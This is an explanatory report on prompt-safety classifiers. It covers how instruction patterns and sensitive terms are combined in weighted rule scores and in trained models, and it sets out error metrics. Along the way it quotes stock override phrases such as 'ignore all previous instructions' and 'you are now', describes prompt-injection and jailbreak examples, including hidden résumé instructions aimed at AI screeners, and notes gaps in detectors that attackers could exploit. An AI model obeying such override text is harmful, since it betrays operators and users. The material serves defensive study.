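# Detecting harmful prompts by combining instruction patterns with sensitive terms

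## What cues does a prompt classifier use, and why combine them?

A prompt classifier is a program that scores the risk of text a user sends to a large language model. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use these classifiers to stop requests for help with malware, weapons or fraud, and attempts to make a model disregard its operator's rules. Because the classifier is separate from the model that writes the answers, an operator can change what it blocks without retraining the model. This is one of the arguments Islam and Surdeanu (2026) make in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*.

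Many classifiers use two kinds of cues. One is the way the prompt instructs the model, for example with a how-to question or an order to ignore earlier rules. The other is the mention of a sensitive subject. Each is weak evidence alone, because people often ask how-to questions, and they write about wars, drugs and computer viruses for ordinary reasons.

### Where the classifier sits and what it returns

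In the simplest arrangement, the classifier is a gateway in front of the model. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of this type, Shire and Kim (2026) assume a gateway that receives a single piece of text, without access to earlier messages or the model's reply, and either forwards or blocks it. They point out that a mistaken block is final because the text never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a chatbot's mistaken refusal by rephrasing.

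Deployed systems usually check at more than one point. Slack filters both the requests to its language models and their responses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. These classifiers can also cut off a reply partway through.

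A check can also run after the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude receives a short extra instruction after each response and returns a verdict on the conversation, the type of harm involved and a priority score for human reviewers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this check only marks conversations for investigation, and Anthropic leaves blocking to its real-time safeguards.

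A classifier typically gives each prompt a score and flags any prompt that scores above a threshold set by the operator. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, treat the score and the decision to flag as separate things to evaluate, because a detector can rank attacks above harmless prompts quite well on average and still block too many legitimate users at the threshold it runs with. They also discuss passing prompts with uncertain, mid-range scores to a slower model or a person.

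A flag can lead to responses other than refusal. When the cybersecurity classifier on Claude Opus 5 flags a request, Anthropic by default reruns the request on the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic uses flags from its self-harm classifier to point users towards professional support.

### Harmful requests and prompt injection

The term "risky prompt" covers two different problems, and a detector for one may be of little use against the other.

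A harmful request asks for content or help that would hurt someone. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) instructs a model acting as a classifier to treat a prompt as harmful if it attempts to extract private information, generate misinformation, create hateful, violent or sexual content, or enable cyberattacks, fraud or other illegal activity. It defines a safe prompt as "a legitimate, benign request", which is close to circular and leaves the hard cases to the classifier's judgement.

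Prompt injection is an attempt to override the instructions a model already has. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security foundation's list of the main risks in language-model applications, defines it broadly as input that alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of an app whose developer has told the model to translate whatever the user types into French. The user types an order to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, and the model does so. This harms nobody, so a classifier that strictly followed the definition in *Paved with True Intents* might let the prompt through. The same trick is serious when the model can read email or run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August 2026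 edition ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, though recorded incidents are still relatively few.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training to answer a request it would normally refuse. It often pairs a harmful request with wording borrowed from injection, such as a fictional persona that has no rules. An earlier OWASP entry, *LLM01*, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters.

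Akinrele and Gowda train their detectors on a mix of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and a set of injection attacks from the company deepset, while *PIDS-Bench* covers only injection. A high score on one of these collections is therefore weak evidence of how well the same detector would do on the other.

### Instruction patterns and sensitive terms

An instruction pattern is wording that tells the model how to act. The main types are procedural requests ("how do I", "step by step"), role-play frames ("act as", "you are now") and override orders, which tell the model to forget or ignore what came before. Some types are much stronger evidence of a harmful prompt than others. Millions of harmless prompts contain a how-to question, but few people have an innocent reason to order a model to drop its safety rules. Akinrele and Gowda therefore give override orders the largest weight of any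 cue in their rule set and ignore procedural wording unless stronger evidence accompanies it.

A sensitive term is a word or phrase from a risky subject area. The classifier's list covers malware, credential theft, computer break-ins, weapons and explosives.

Commercial tools also distinguish between subject and action. Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection* (2025) sorts its checks into "Content", such as source code or customer data in a prompt, and "Intent", such as jailbreak attempts or requests for malicious code. Personal information appears in both categories because an employee might paste a customer's address into a chatbot, while another user might try to extract one from it.

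Crossing the two cues gives four kinds of prompt. The examples below are mild ones, with the correct label for each.

| | Contains a sensitive term | Contains no sensitive term |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains an instruction pattern** | "How to kill a Python process": harmless | "Give me step-by-step instructions for baking bread": harmless |
| **Contains no instruction pattern** | "Which explosives did miners use in the 1880s?": harmless | "My ex won't tell me where she lives now. Which street is this photo from?": harmful |

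Of the four prompts, only the one with neither cue is harmful. A classifier that counted cues would rank it as the safest and the Python question as the most dangerous. These examples are hand-picked, and real attacks show the cues far more often than ordinary prompts do. But which cues a prompt contains does not determine its label. Islam and Surdeanu illustrate this with "How to kill a computer process?" and "How to kill someone?", which share a how-to pattern and a sensitive word and differ only in what follows that word.

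Verbs like "kill", "bypass" and "extract" are ambiguous because the harm in the instruction depends on what it is applied to. When the prompt names the object, a classifier that uses the whole sentence can distinguish killing a process from killing a person. In a subtler case, Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 allow scanning source code for vulnerabilities, but scanning binaries (compiled programs, without their source) may trigger a fallback. The two tasks are nearly the same, but someone who has the source code is more likely to be working on their own software.

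Sometimes the text doesn't include the fact that determines whether a prompt is harmful, so no combination of words in it can fully resolve the case. A question about getting past a laptop's login screen reads the same whether the laptop belongs to the person asking or to someone else. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the same difficulty with questions about nuclear research, which may come from a legitimate scientist or from someone who wants to build a bomb.

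### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss attacks or flag harmless prompts, and operators measure its performance by counting both kinds of error. Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 1,000 labeled prompts, 100 attacks and 900 harmless ones, and gets the following (invented) result.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Harmless prompts** | 45 | 855 | 900 |

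Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The 20 it missed are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, 36% of the flags are wrong because harmless prompts outnumber attacks nine to one. Precision gets worse as attacks become rarer.

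Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, and never lowers either. Papers often report two summary figures, F1 and ROC-AUC. F1 is calculated at one threshold as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.71 here. ROC-AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

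Published figures need some care even when the definitions are clear. Axios reports that the nuclear classifier Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration caught 94.8% of harmful queries in tests and raised no false alarms. The test prompts were synthetic, however, and a classifier that raises no false alarms on a finite test set may still raise some in real traffic. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, rising to 94% for the high-priority ones. Their labels came from a stronger classifier, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier and leaves out harmful conversations that both methods missed.

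The choice of test prompts matters at least as much. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts from sources that were not used to train or tune the classifier. Akinrele and Gowda use three such collections and keep them out of every earlier step, including designing the rules and choosing the threshold. The first mixes harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second mixes injection attacks with harmless prompts full of suspicious wording, and the third is a larger, balanced injection benchmark. The first is probably the easiest, since a detector could do well on it by recognising only dangerous subjects.

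A detector can miss many more attacks when it is tested on unfamiliar material. DistilBERT, a small language model that Shire and Kim trained as a detector, found nearly all attacks in most of their tests, but its recall fell to 0.435 on attacks from the domain of computer code.

### From keyword filters to combined cues

The simplest prompt classifier is a word list. PromptShield's *Injection Pattern Detector*, for example, has four rules, for phrases that tell a model to ignore previous instructions, reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), disable its guardrails or override system instructions. Such a filter is fast and gives the same answer every time, and engineers can see exactly which phrase triggered it. However, PromptShield's documentation says the detector cannot interpret intent or take the conversation into account.

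The keyword baseline in *PIDS-Bench* is somewhat wider, with patterns for override phrases, role-play, encoded text and attempts to extract the system prompt. It flags a prompt if any pattern matches. Shire and Kim include it only as a lower bound for the trained detectors to beat.

A filter that looks only for override phrases would miss many injections. Shire and Kim sorted the roughly 18,000 injection examples in their collection by strategy, and only 29% fell under explicit override orders. Another 24% built a false context around the model and contained no override order. The collection comes from public datasets and generated variants, so the shares in live traffic may differ.

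The any-match rule also causes problems, as a small calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that sensitive terms appear in 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts, how-to wording appears in 50% of attacks and 20% of harmless prompts, and the two cues occur independently within each group.

| Flag the prompt if it contains | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| a sensitive term | 60% | 5% |
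| how-to wording | 50% | 20% |
| either cue | 80% | 24% |
| both cues | 30% | 1% |

Flagging prompts that contain either an instruction pattern or a sensitive term catches most attacks, but it also stops about a quarter of harmless prompts, which makes the product unusable. Requiring both cuts false alarms to an estimated 1% of harmless prompts but lets 70% of attacks through. The 1% is optimistic because it assumes that the two cues occur independently. They often occur together in the harmless prompts of some users, such as system administrators, who ask how to kill processes as part of their job.

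With a weighted score, a classifier doesn't have to apply just one of these rules to every prompt. A strong cue, such as an override order, can have enough weight to cross the threshold alone, while how-to wording adds to the score only when it appears with a sensitive term. Weighting still cannot detect attacks that contain neither cue. These make up 20% of the attacks in this example, so a classifier that uses only these two cues cannot exceed 80% recall without flagging prompts that contain neither.

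## How do hand-written rules turn the cues into a risk score?

A rule-based scorer searches a prompt for patterns that an engineer wrote in advance and gives points for each match. Most scorers of this kind use some version of the same formula:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ + Σ vᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ − Σ uₖsₖ

Here cᵢ is either 1 if the prompt contains cue i and 0 if not, or the number of times the cue appears. The weight wᵢ is the number of points for that cue. The second sum contains the interaction terms. The product cᵢcⱼ is zero unless both cues are present, so the bonus vᵢⱼ applies only to the combination. The last sum contains the suppressors, which subtract points when the context looks harmless, for example because the user mentions a class assignment.

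Simple tools use little more than the first sum. The open-source library llm-kernel combines weighted matches for override orders, role changes, jailbreak phrases and a few other signals into a total that cannot exceed 1. Its developers warn that an attacker can evade it just by rewording the prompt. They also say nobody should rely on it "as a security boundary on its own".

Hu (2026), in *Research on Security Enhancement Methods for Adversarial Robust Large Language Model Intelligent*, uses an even simpler sum to protect a medical assistant. It gives equal weight to how often abnormal commands appear, how far the prompt tries to change the assistant's role, and how unreasonable its control statements are. The assistant treats a total of 0.5 or more as an injection. If each cue runs from 0 to 1, a single cue can add at most one third to the total, so an override order would have to raise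 at least two cues to count as an attack. Hu does not explain how to calculate any of the cues.

### What an interaction term adds

An engineer can require two yes/no cues to appear together without adding an interaction term, by giving each cue a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 2.

This stops working when the scorer counts matches. Suppose each sensitive term and each how-to phrase adds 1 point, and the engineer is considering a 3-point bonus for prompts that contain both kinds of cue.

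| Prompt | Sensitive terms | How-to phrases | Plain sum | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history question that mentions grenades, artillery and mustard gas | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A request for instructions for making a weapon | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The plain sum ranks the history question as the riskier prompt. With the bonus, a threshold of 4 separates the two correctly, but a history question with four sensitive terms would also reach it. Capping the count of sensitive terms is therefore at least as important as the bonus. If any number of sensitive terms counted as 1, the plain sum would work without the bonus.

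Even with yes/no cues, the score needs interaction terms when the operator wants to flag more than one combination. Suppose the operator wants to flag prompts that combine a how-to request with a sensitive term, or a role-play frame with a claim that no rules apply. The operator also wants to allow prompts that combine a how-to request with a role-play frame ("act as a chef and tell me how to poach an egg"), or a sensitive term with a claim about rules ("were there really no rules about poison gas in 1914?").

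The four cues have weights h (how-to), s (sensitive term), r (role-play) and n (no rules), and the threshold is t. To flag the two risky combinations, the weights must satisfy h + s ≥ t and r + n ≥ t, so all four add up to at least 2t. To allow the two harmless ones, they must satisfy h + r < t and s + n < t, so the same four add up to less than 2t. No set of weights can meet all four conditions. Adding an interaction term for each risky pair solves this, because the scorer can then give points to those pairs and none to the single cues.

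### The Instruction Boundary Violation Score

Akinrele and Gowda give a complete list of weights for their rule set, the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, so a reader can work through a prompt's score by hand. They treat an injection as an attempt to upset the order of authority between the operator's instructions and the user's text. They therefore give the most weight to wording that claims authority and very little to dangerous subjects. The first version of the score produced a single number. The second version, described here, also records each rule that matched.

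Before matching, the program applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that replaces variants such as full-width letters with their ordinary forms. It then changes everything to lower case, deletes zero-width (invisible) characters and reduces repeated spaces. Without this cleanup, simple changes to the characters could hide a phrase from the rules.

The cleaned text then goes through seven families of rules.

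| Rule family | What it matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Orders to ignore, forget, bypass or replace earlier instructions, policies or guardrails | 3.6 |
| System spoofing | Labels such as "system:" or "developer:", which imitate a privileged source | 3.1 |
| Evasion | Encoded or split-up text, requests for encoding, wording about avoiding detection | 2.8 |
| Tool directive | Orders to run hidden commands or send data out through a tool | 1.8 |
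| Role redefinition | "You are now", "act as", "pretend to be" | 1.2 |
| Harmful domain | Malware, credential theft, break-ins, weapons, explosives | 0.9 |
| Procedural wording | "Step by step", "exact instructions" and similar | 0.4 |

An override order adds four times as much to the score as a match for a harmful subject and nine times as much as a how-to phrase. The harmful-domain family has four rules, for malware, phishing, break-ins and weapons. If each adds its own 0.9, as Akinrele and Gowda describe for matched rules in general, a prompt that touches on all four subjects scores 3.6, the same as an override order. A request to summarise a week of crime news could reach that score. But several expressions that match the same rule seem to count only once, so repeating the names of weapons would not raise the score.

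Two families of cues count only when other evidence supports them, a restriction called anchoring. Procedural wording counts only if the prompt also contains evidence of an attempt to break the order of authority, or contains both a harmful subject and evasion. Even then, the program counts at most two procedural phrases. Ordinary tool requests, such as asking the model to call a function, need similar support.

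### Cues in the same prompt and cues close together

The interaction terms add points for the following combinations.

| Combination | Bonus | Where the cues must be |
|---|---|---|
| Override and system spoofing | 2.4 | Anywhere in the prompt |
| A "system" or "developer" label and an override verb | 2.6 | Within 140 characters of each other, in either order |
| Evasion with an override, system spoofing or a tool directive | 2.0 | Anywhere |
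| Tool directive, system spoofing, and either an override or evasion | 1.0 | Anywhere |
| Harmful domain and evasion | 2.2 | Anywhere |
| Harmful domain, anchored procedural wording, and either evasion or risky tool use | 0.8 (probably) | Anywhere |

The program adds another 1.0 to the risk score for highly specific evidence: an override with system spoofing, a label close to an override verb, or a harmful subject with evasion.

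The weight of 0.8 is uncertain. A text copy of the paper has 8.0, which is probably a misprint because it is more than three times as large as any other bonus. None of the five example prompts that Akinrele and Gowda score triggers this rule, so they can't be used to check the weight.

Only one of these rules measures the distance between cues. The others require co-occurrence, meaning that both cues appear somewhere in the prompt, even pages apart. The proximity rule is stricter because the cues must be within 140 characters of each other, which is about 25 English words.

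The proximity rule makes little difference to an obvious attack. A prompt with a fake "system:" label and a complete override order scores 12.7 if the two are close together and 10.1 if they are far apart, both very high on this scale. The rule matters more when the order is worded unusually. A label with only a verb such as "ignore" nearby scores 3.1 + 2.6 + 1.0 = 6.7, even if the rest of the sentence matches no override pattern. If the verb is further away, the score falls to 3.1. A lone verb is such weak evidence that the rule would flag far too many prompts if it accepted one anywhere in a long text. A developer could still trigger the rule by pasting in a chat template containing "system:" and asking how to make a search ignore capital letters.

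Co-occurrence causes more errors in long prompts because unrelated cues have more chances to appear together. A security analyst might ask for a summary of an incident report that mentions malware and includes a file's fingerprint, a long string of hexadecimal digits. The evasion rules look for such strings because attackers use them to encode instructions. If the fingerprint matches, the report scores 0.9 for the subject, 2.8 for evasion, 2.2 for the combination and 1.0 for specific evidence, for a total of 6.9. The rules don't check whether the string is related to the word "malware".

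A scorer can also limit the distance between cues by splitting the text. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a safety filter for chatbots that school students use. Its trained classifier scores each sentence separately and takes the highest score, so a long harmless passage cannot dilute one harmful sentence. But it never combines a sensitive term in one sentence with a how-to request in the next, as a 140-character window can.

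### Suppressors, the length penalty and the alert

Akinrele and Gowda use two suppressors. One subtracts 1.2 from the risk score when the prompt mentions research, a class, homework, defence, safety or history. The other subtracts 1.0 when the prompt discusses system prompts, injection or jailbreak detection, or quotes a role label.

Neither deduction applies if the prompt contains an override order, evasion or a harmful subject, and risky tool use also rules out the 1.0 deduction. Without these conditions, anyone could lower the score of an attack by saying it was for homework.

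The suppressors work well when a student asks, for a class, what the label "system:" does in a prompt. The label scores 3.1, and the two deductions lower the total to 0.9. But if the same student asks why "ignore all previous instructions" works on chatbots, the quoted phrase matches an override rule and switches off both suppressors, so this equally innocent question scores at least 3.6. A student asking how to recognise phishing gets no deduction either, because phishing is a harmful subject. The program cannot distinguish a quoted order from a real one, so Akinrele and Gowda chose to ignore the claimed context whenever the stronger cues appear.

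The rules subtract 0.4 points from the score of a prompt longer than 220 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.6 if it is longer than 320. This corrects only slightly for cues that appear together by chance. The analyst's incident report would drop from 6.9 to 6.3. But an attacker who pads a prompt with irrelevant text can lower its score by at most 0.6.

The program also sets a separate yes/no alert for prompts with especially strong evidence. Any one of these conditions is enough:

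- an override and system spoofing both appear
- a "system" or "developer" label appears within 140 characters of an override verb
- a harmful subject and evasion both appear, and the score is at least 5.0
- at least two of override, system spoofing, evasion and risky tool use appear, and the score is at least 7.0
- the score is at least 9.0.

The alert adds nothing to the score. It helps a reviewer quickly distinguish a prompt with a recognisable attack structure from one whose points came from weaker cues. The incident report would still trigger the alert.

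### Five prompts scored by hand

Akinrele and Gowda publish scores for five prompts from their test data. The table paraphrases the prompts and recalculates each score from the weights.

| Prompt | Calculation | Published score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to act as a persona that can bypass any restrictions | 3.6 (override) + 1.2 (role) = 4.8 | 4.8 | No |
| Tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and send a secret word in encoded form | 3.6 (override) + 2.8 (evasion) + 2.0 (combination) = 8.4 | 8.4 | Yes |
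| Asks for a story about retired computer experts who defraud credit card systems and get away with it | 0.9 (harmful domain) + 2.8 (evasion) + 2.2 (combination) + 1.0 (specific evidence) = 6.9 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Asks for the next steps in a known method of gaining administrator rights on a computer, and for help covering it up | 0.9 (harmful domain) | 0.9 | No |
| Sets up a role-play about security research and asks for the steps of a text-message phishing attack | 0.9 (harmful domain) | 0.9 | No |

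Four of the calculations match the published scores. The calculated score for the credit card story is 0.4 too high, probably because it omits the length penalty, which is exactly 0.4 for prompts of 221 to 320 tokens. Akinrele and Gowda do not list this penalty among the rules that applied, but they print only an excerpt of the prompt, and the full version could well be that long. Neither suppressor can explain the gap, because the prompt contains both a harmful subject and evasion.

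The request for fiction scores about seven times as high as the direct request for help with a break-in because its mention of not getting caught matches an evasion rule. The break-in request also asks for help with concealment, but in words that match no evasion rule. If they had matched one, the program would have added 2.8 for evasion, 0.4 because the how-to wording would have become anchored, and 4.0 in bonuses (taking the interaction with procedural wording as 0.8). The total would have been 8.1 instead of 0.9.

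An engineer could fix this case by adding the missing phrase to the evasion rules, but the larger problem is that interaction terms magnify gaps in the lists they depend on. Missing an evasion phrase lowers the score by 7.2 points here, rather than the 2.8 it would in a plain sum, because every bonus that depends on the phrase is lost too.

### What anchoring saves and what it misses

The break-in and phishing requests both contain a sensitive term and how-to wording, the combination a prompt classifier might be expected to look for. Each scores 0.9, the same as a prompt that only mentions malware. The program records the how-to wording but gives it no points because there is no anchor.

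The benefit is clear with ordinary questions. "Give me step-by-step instructions for baking bread" scores zero. "How do I remove malware from my laptop, step by step?" scores 0.9, and asking for step-by-step instructions adds nothing to that score.

Removing the anchor would not help the program tell that question from the phishing request, because both contain the same two cues. If how-to wording counted whenever it appeared with a harmful subject, and the 0.8 bonus applied too, both would rise to 2.1. To separate them, the program would need patterns that also match the verb and its object, whatever weights it used.

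Anchoring gives up some useful evidence, though. Two prompts with identical cues must get the same score, but that score can reflect how often such prompts are attacks. In the earlier invented example, 30% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts contained both a sensitive term and how-to wording. If real traffic were similar, the combination should get more points than a sensitive term alone. This might not hold at a company with many system administrators, where harmless prompts may often contain both.

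The choice makes more sense because the score is mainly meant to detect injections, and the phishing prompt is a plain harmful request. A prompt such as "Act as a travel guide and plan a weekend in Rome" scores 1.2 for role redefinition, which is higher than the phishing request's score. Any threshold low enough to block the phishing request would also block the travel prompt.

Akinrele and Gowda pass the score to trained models rather than using it as a complete classifier. The models receive it as a single number or as a list of its components, and learn how much weight to give it. Akinrele and Gowda also store the name of each matching rule with the prompt, including rules that added no points. A reviewer of the phishing request can therefore see that the program found a phishing term, a list of steps and a claim of defensive research, and why only the phishing term counted.

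### Building the list of sensitive terms

These scores depend on which terms are on the list. Four rules for harmful subjects are enough for a research prototype, but a public chatbot needs wider coverage, and each extra term can also match harmless prompts.

Fei and colleagues began with about 20,000 harmful keywords and variants. They collected risk themes and keywords from public sets of harmful requests, used a language model to check the terms in context for harmless or figurative meanings, and then reviewed them by hand. To decide which terms were the strongest evidence, they compared how often each one appeared in unsafe and safe examples. Their measure is a smoothed odds ratio:

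S(w) = [(unsafe examples with w + 1) ÷ (unsafe examples without w + 1)] ÷ [(safe examples with w + 1) ÷ (safe examples without w + 1)]

A value of 1 means the term is no more typical of unsafe examples than of safe ones. The added 1s are the smoothing, which prevents division by zero and stops a rare term from getting an enormous score just because no safe example contains it. The following invented figures show the effect for 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples.

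| Term | Unsafe examples with it | Safe examples with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common term, almost always harmful | 60 | 2 | 21.6 |
| A common term with many harmless uses | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| A rare term | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |

Without smoothing, the rare term would have an infinite score and rank first on the strength of two examples.

Fei and colleagues ranked all the candidates in this way and tried keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5%, which would be about 1,000 terms, gave the best F1 score, but the final list has only 350. The team used expert review and feedback from live use to remove noisy terms and add a few dangerous ones that the ranking had missed, so it must have discarded well over half of the top 5%.

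The discarded or down-weighted terms include "commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex". These can get high risk scores, but students also use them in legitimate questions about law, civics and health, such as how free speech differs from hate speech. An odds ratio depends on the examples used to calculate it, so if the safe examples contain few civics questions, "hate speech" will look like strong evidence of harm. Adding more unsafe examples will not correct this. The remedy is to collect safe examples from the people who will use the product.

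Longer terms also help. Fei and colleagues' examples of unsafe keywords include "credit card theft" and "explosive device construction", rather than "credit card" or "explosive". These phrases combine a subject with an action, so they are less ambiguous than shorter terms. But they match fewer prompts, because people can describe the same thing in many other ways.

The filter uses the list in two stages. It first screens every query for the 350 severe terms. Queries that pass go to the trained classifier, which looks at their context, and then the filter checks for the thousands of milder terms. This resembles anchoring in that the filter considers other evidence before a milder term can determine the result. The team pruned the severe list so heavily because a severe term can determine the result without that evidence.

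### Adding up findings without counting them twice

Interaction terms make two cues worth more together than separately. Sometimes the opposite is appropriate, because several findings can come from the same trick.

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, faced this problem with a filter for job applications. Some applicants hide instructions in their résumés, hoping to get a high rating from an AI screener. The filter looks for hidden text, suspicious characters and wording that addresses the evaluator, so one sentence can produce several findings if it is in white, zero-size type and tells the screener to ignore its instructions.

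The filter gives each finding a weight for its severity and sorts them from strongest to weakest. The strongest counts in full. Each further finding adds half its weight multiplied by the distance still left between the current score and 1:

new score = old score + ½ × weight × (1 − old score)

With invented weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.68, whereas a plain sum would be 1.3. Sorting the findings matters because only the first is added at full weight. A weight of 0.8 followed by 0.2 gives 0.82, while the reverse order would give 0.52.

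The filter labels a document suspicious at 0.30 and malicious at 0.70. Its formula raises the number of weak signals needed to reach the top of the scale. Barach argues that it prevents weak signals alone from pushing a document that high, since a false accusation would hurt a real applicant, but enough of them still can. If every finding had a weight of 0.2, three would be enough for "suspicious" and eleven for "malicious", compared with two and four under a plain sum. A long résumé with odd formatting could still collect eleven minor findings, so an operator who wanted to rule out a "malicious" label from weak signals alone would have to cap their total.

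The score for two cues together should depend on how they are related. Adding their weights is right if the weights measure the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale and the cues are independent both among attacks and among harmless prompts. If the second cue usually accompanies the first whatever the prompt's purpose, as with white type and zero-size type, it should add less than its full weight. If harmless prompts often contain either cue but rarely both, and attacks often contain both, the pair should score more than the sum of its weights. In the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, the separate weights for a harmful subject and evasion total 3.7 points, but the two score 6.9 together. The increase is justified only if the pair is much more typical of attacks than the individual cues suggest.

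An engineer can guess at these relationships but needs labelled examples to measure them. Barach did not calibrate the weights on labelled data from real applications, and advises operators to adjust them for their own documents.

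## How do trained classifiers learn the same combination?

A trained classifier learns its weights from labelled prompts, so nobody has to guess how many points an override order deserves. The engineer still chooses what information the classifier receives about each prompt, which determines whether it can learn that two cues together mean more than the sum of the two. A classifier that receives only word counts has to add up the evidence word by word, while one that processes the whole sentence can also learn how one word changes the meaning of another.

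### Counting words and word pairs

The simplest trained classifiers turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, one for each term in a fixed vocabulary. The usual method is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a higher value to terms that are rare in the training data:

value of term t = (number of times t appears in the prompt) × ln(N ÷ nₜ)

N is the number of training prompts, and nₜ is the number that contain the term t. In a collection of 10,000 prompts, a word that appears in 9,000 of them has a multiplier of 0.1, and a word that appears in 100 has a multiplier of 4.6. The multiplier measures only rarity, so "malware" has the same value as a harmless word that appears in the same number of prompts.

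The classifier learns which rare terms are risky. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight, adds the products to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights until attacks tend to score near 1 and harmless prompts near 0. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also calculates a weighted sum, but training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups. Both work like a hand-written scorer without interaction terms, but with thousands of weights.

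Counting word pairs lets a classifier capture a little of the interaction between words, but only when the words are next to each other. Shire and Kim count single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and keep those that appear in at least two training prompts but in no more than 95% of them. "Ignore previous" can then have a large weight even if "ignore" and "previous" have small ones.

If a how-to phrase opens a prompt and the sensitive term comes ten words later, no single feature contains both, so the classifier can only add their separate weights. Counting longer sequences would not help much, because an exact sequence of a dozen words hardly ever appears twice in the training data. Adding a feature for every pair of words at any distance is also impractical. Akinrele and Gowda limit their vocabulary to 20,000 terms, and even that would produce about 200 million pairs.

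Cleaning the text before counting can also remove cues. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removes punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Standard stop-word lists include "how", "to", "you", "are" and "now", so this step probably deletes many how-to phrases and role-play openings. Akinrele and Gowda keep stop words and punctuation to avoid losing such cues.

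Rao and colleagues trained an SVM on about 28,000 prompts, and it classified 93.4% of its test prompts correctly. It blocked 96.5% of attacks, but also about 13% of harmless prompts. They report the 96.5% as specificity and conclude that the classifier rarely blocks harmless prompts. However, they treat "harmless" as the positive class, so specificity here is the share of attacks blocked.

### Learning a weight for two cues together

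An engineer can also give logistic regression an explicit interaction term. If p is 1 for a prompt with how-to wording, t is 1 for a prompt with a sensitive term, and both are otherwise 0, the score is:

σ(b + β₁p + β₂t + β₃pt)

Here b is a baseline, and β₃ is the learned version of the bonus in a hand-written scorer. With enough data, its value depends on how strongly the two cues go together in attacks compared with harmless prompts:

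β₃ = ln(A ÷ H)

For attacks, the ratio A is (share with both cues × share with neither) ÷ (share with only the first × share with only the second). H is the same ratio for harmless prompts. A value of 1 means that the cues occur independently.

In the earlier example of hypothetical traffic, 5% of harmless prompts had a sensitive term and 20% had how-to wording. If the two cues remain independent among attacks, β₃ depends only on how often they appear together in harmless prompts.

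| Harmless prompts with both cues | β₃ | Evidence from the two cues together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +1.84 | Stronger than the sum of the two |
| 1% (independent) | 0 | Equal to the sum |
| 3% | −1.93 | Weaker than the sum |

The last row could describe the company with many system administrators. A positive bonus would make the classifier worse there. A classifier trained on the company's own prompts would learn a penalty instead.

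Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, use learned products in a filter that scores pages retrieved by a search system, before a language model receives them. It does not score user prompts. The filter represents each page with five numbers:

z = [r, a, i, ar, ir], score = σ(b + β·z)

The variable r is the search system's relevance rating, a is based on signs of search manipulation such as repeated query terms, and i measures how closely the text resembles an injected instruction. A separate TF-IDF model computes i from words, word pairs and short runs of characters. The product ir lets the filter give instruction-like text more or less weight on a page that ranks highly. The filter doesn't include the product ai, so it gives no special weight to pages that combine manipulation with an instruction.

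With a standard keyword search, the filter reduced how often a malicious page reached the top ten from 94% to 16%, and it wrongly removed 0.59% of clean results. On average across three search methods, a filter based only on instruction-like text let through 42% of malicious pages, compared with 15% for the full filter. A filter based only on signs of manipulation let through 14% but badly damaged the ranking of clean results. These comparisons favour combining the signals, although the filters did not run at the same false-positive rate. Zhou and colleagues never tested r, a and i without the products, so the results don't show whether the products helped.

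### Sentence embeddings with a simple classifier

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent the meaning of a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Akinrele and Gowda use a public embedding model called BGE-small without changing it and train only a logistic regression on its output.

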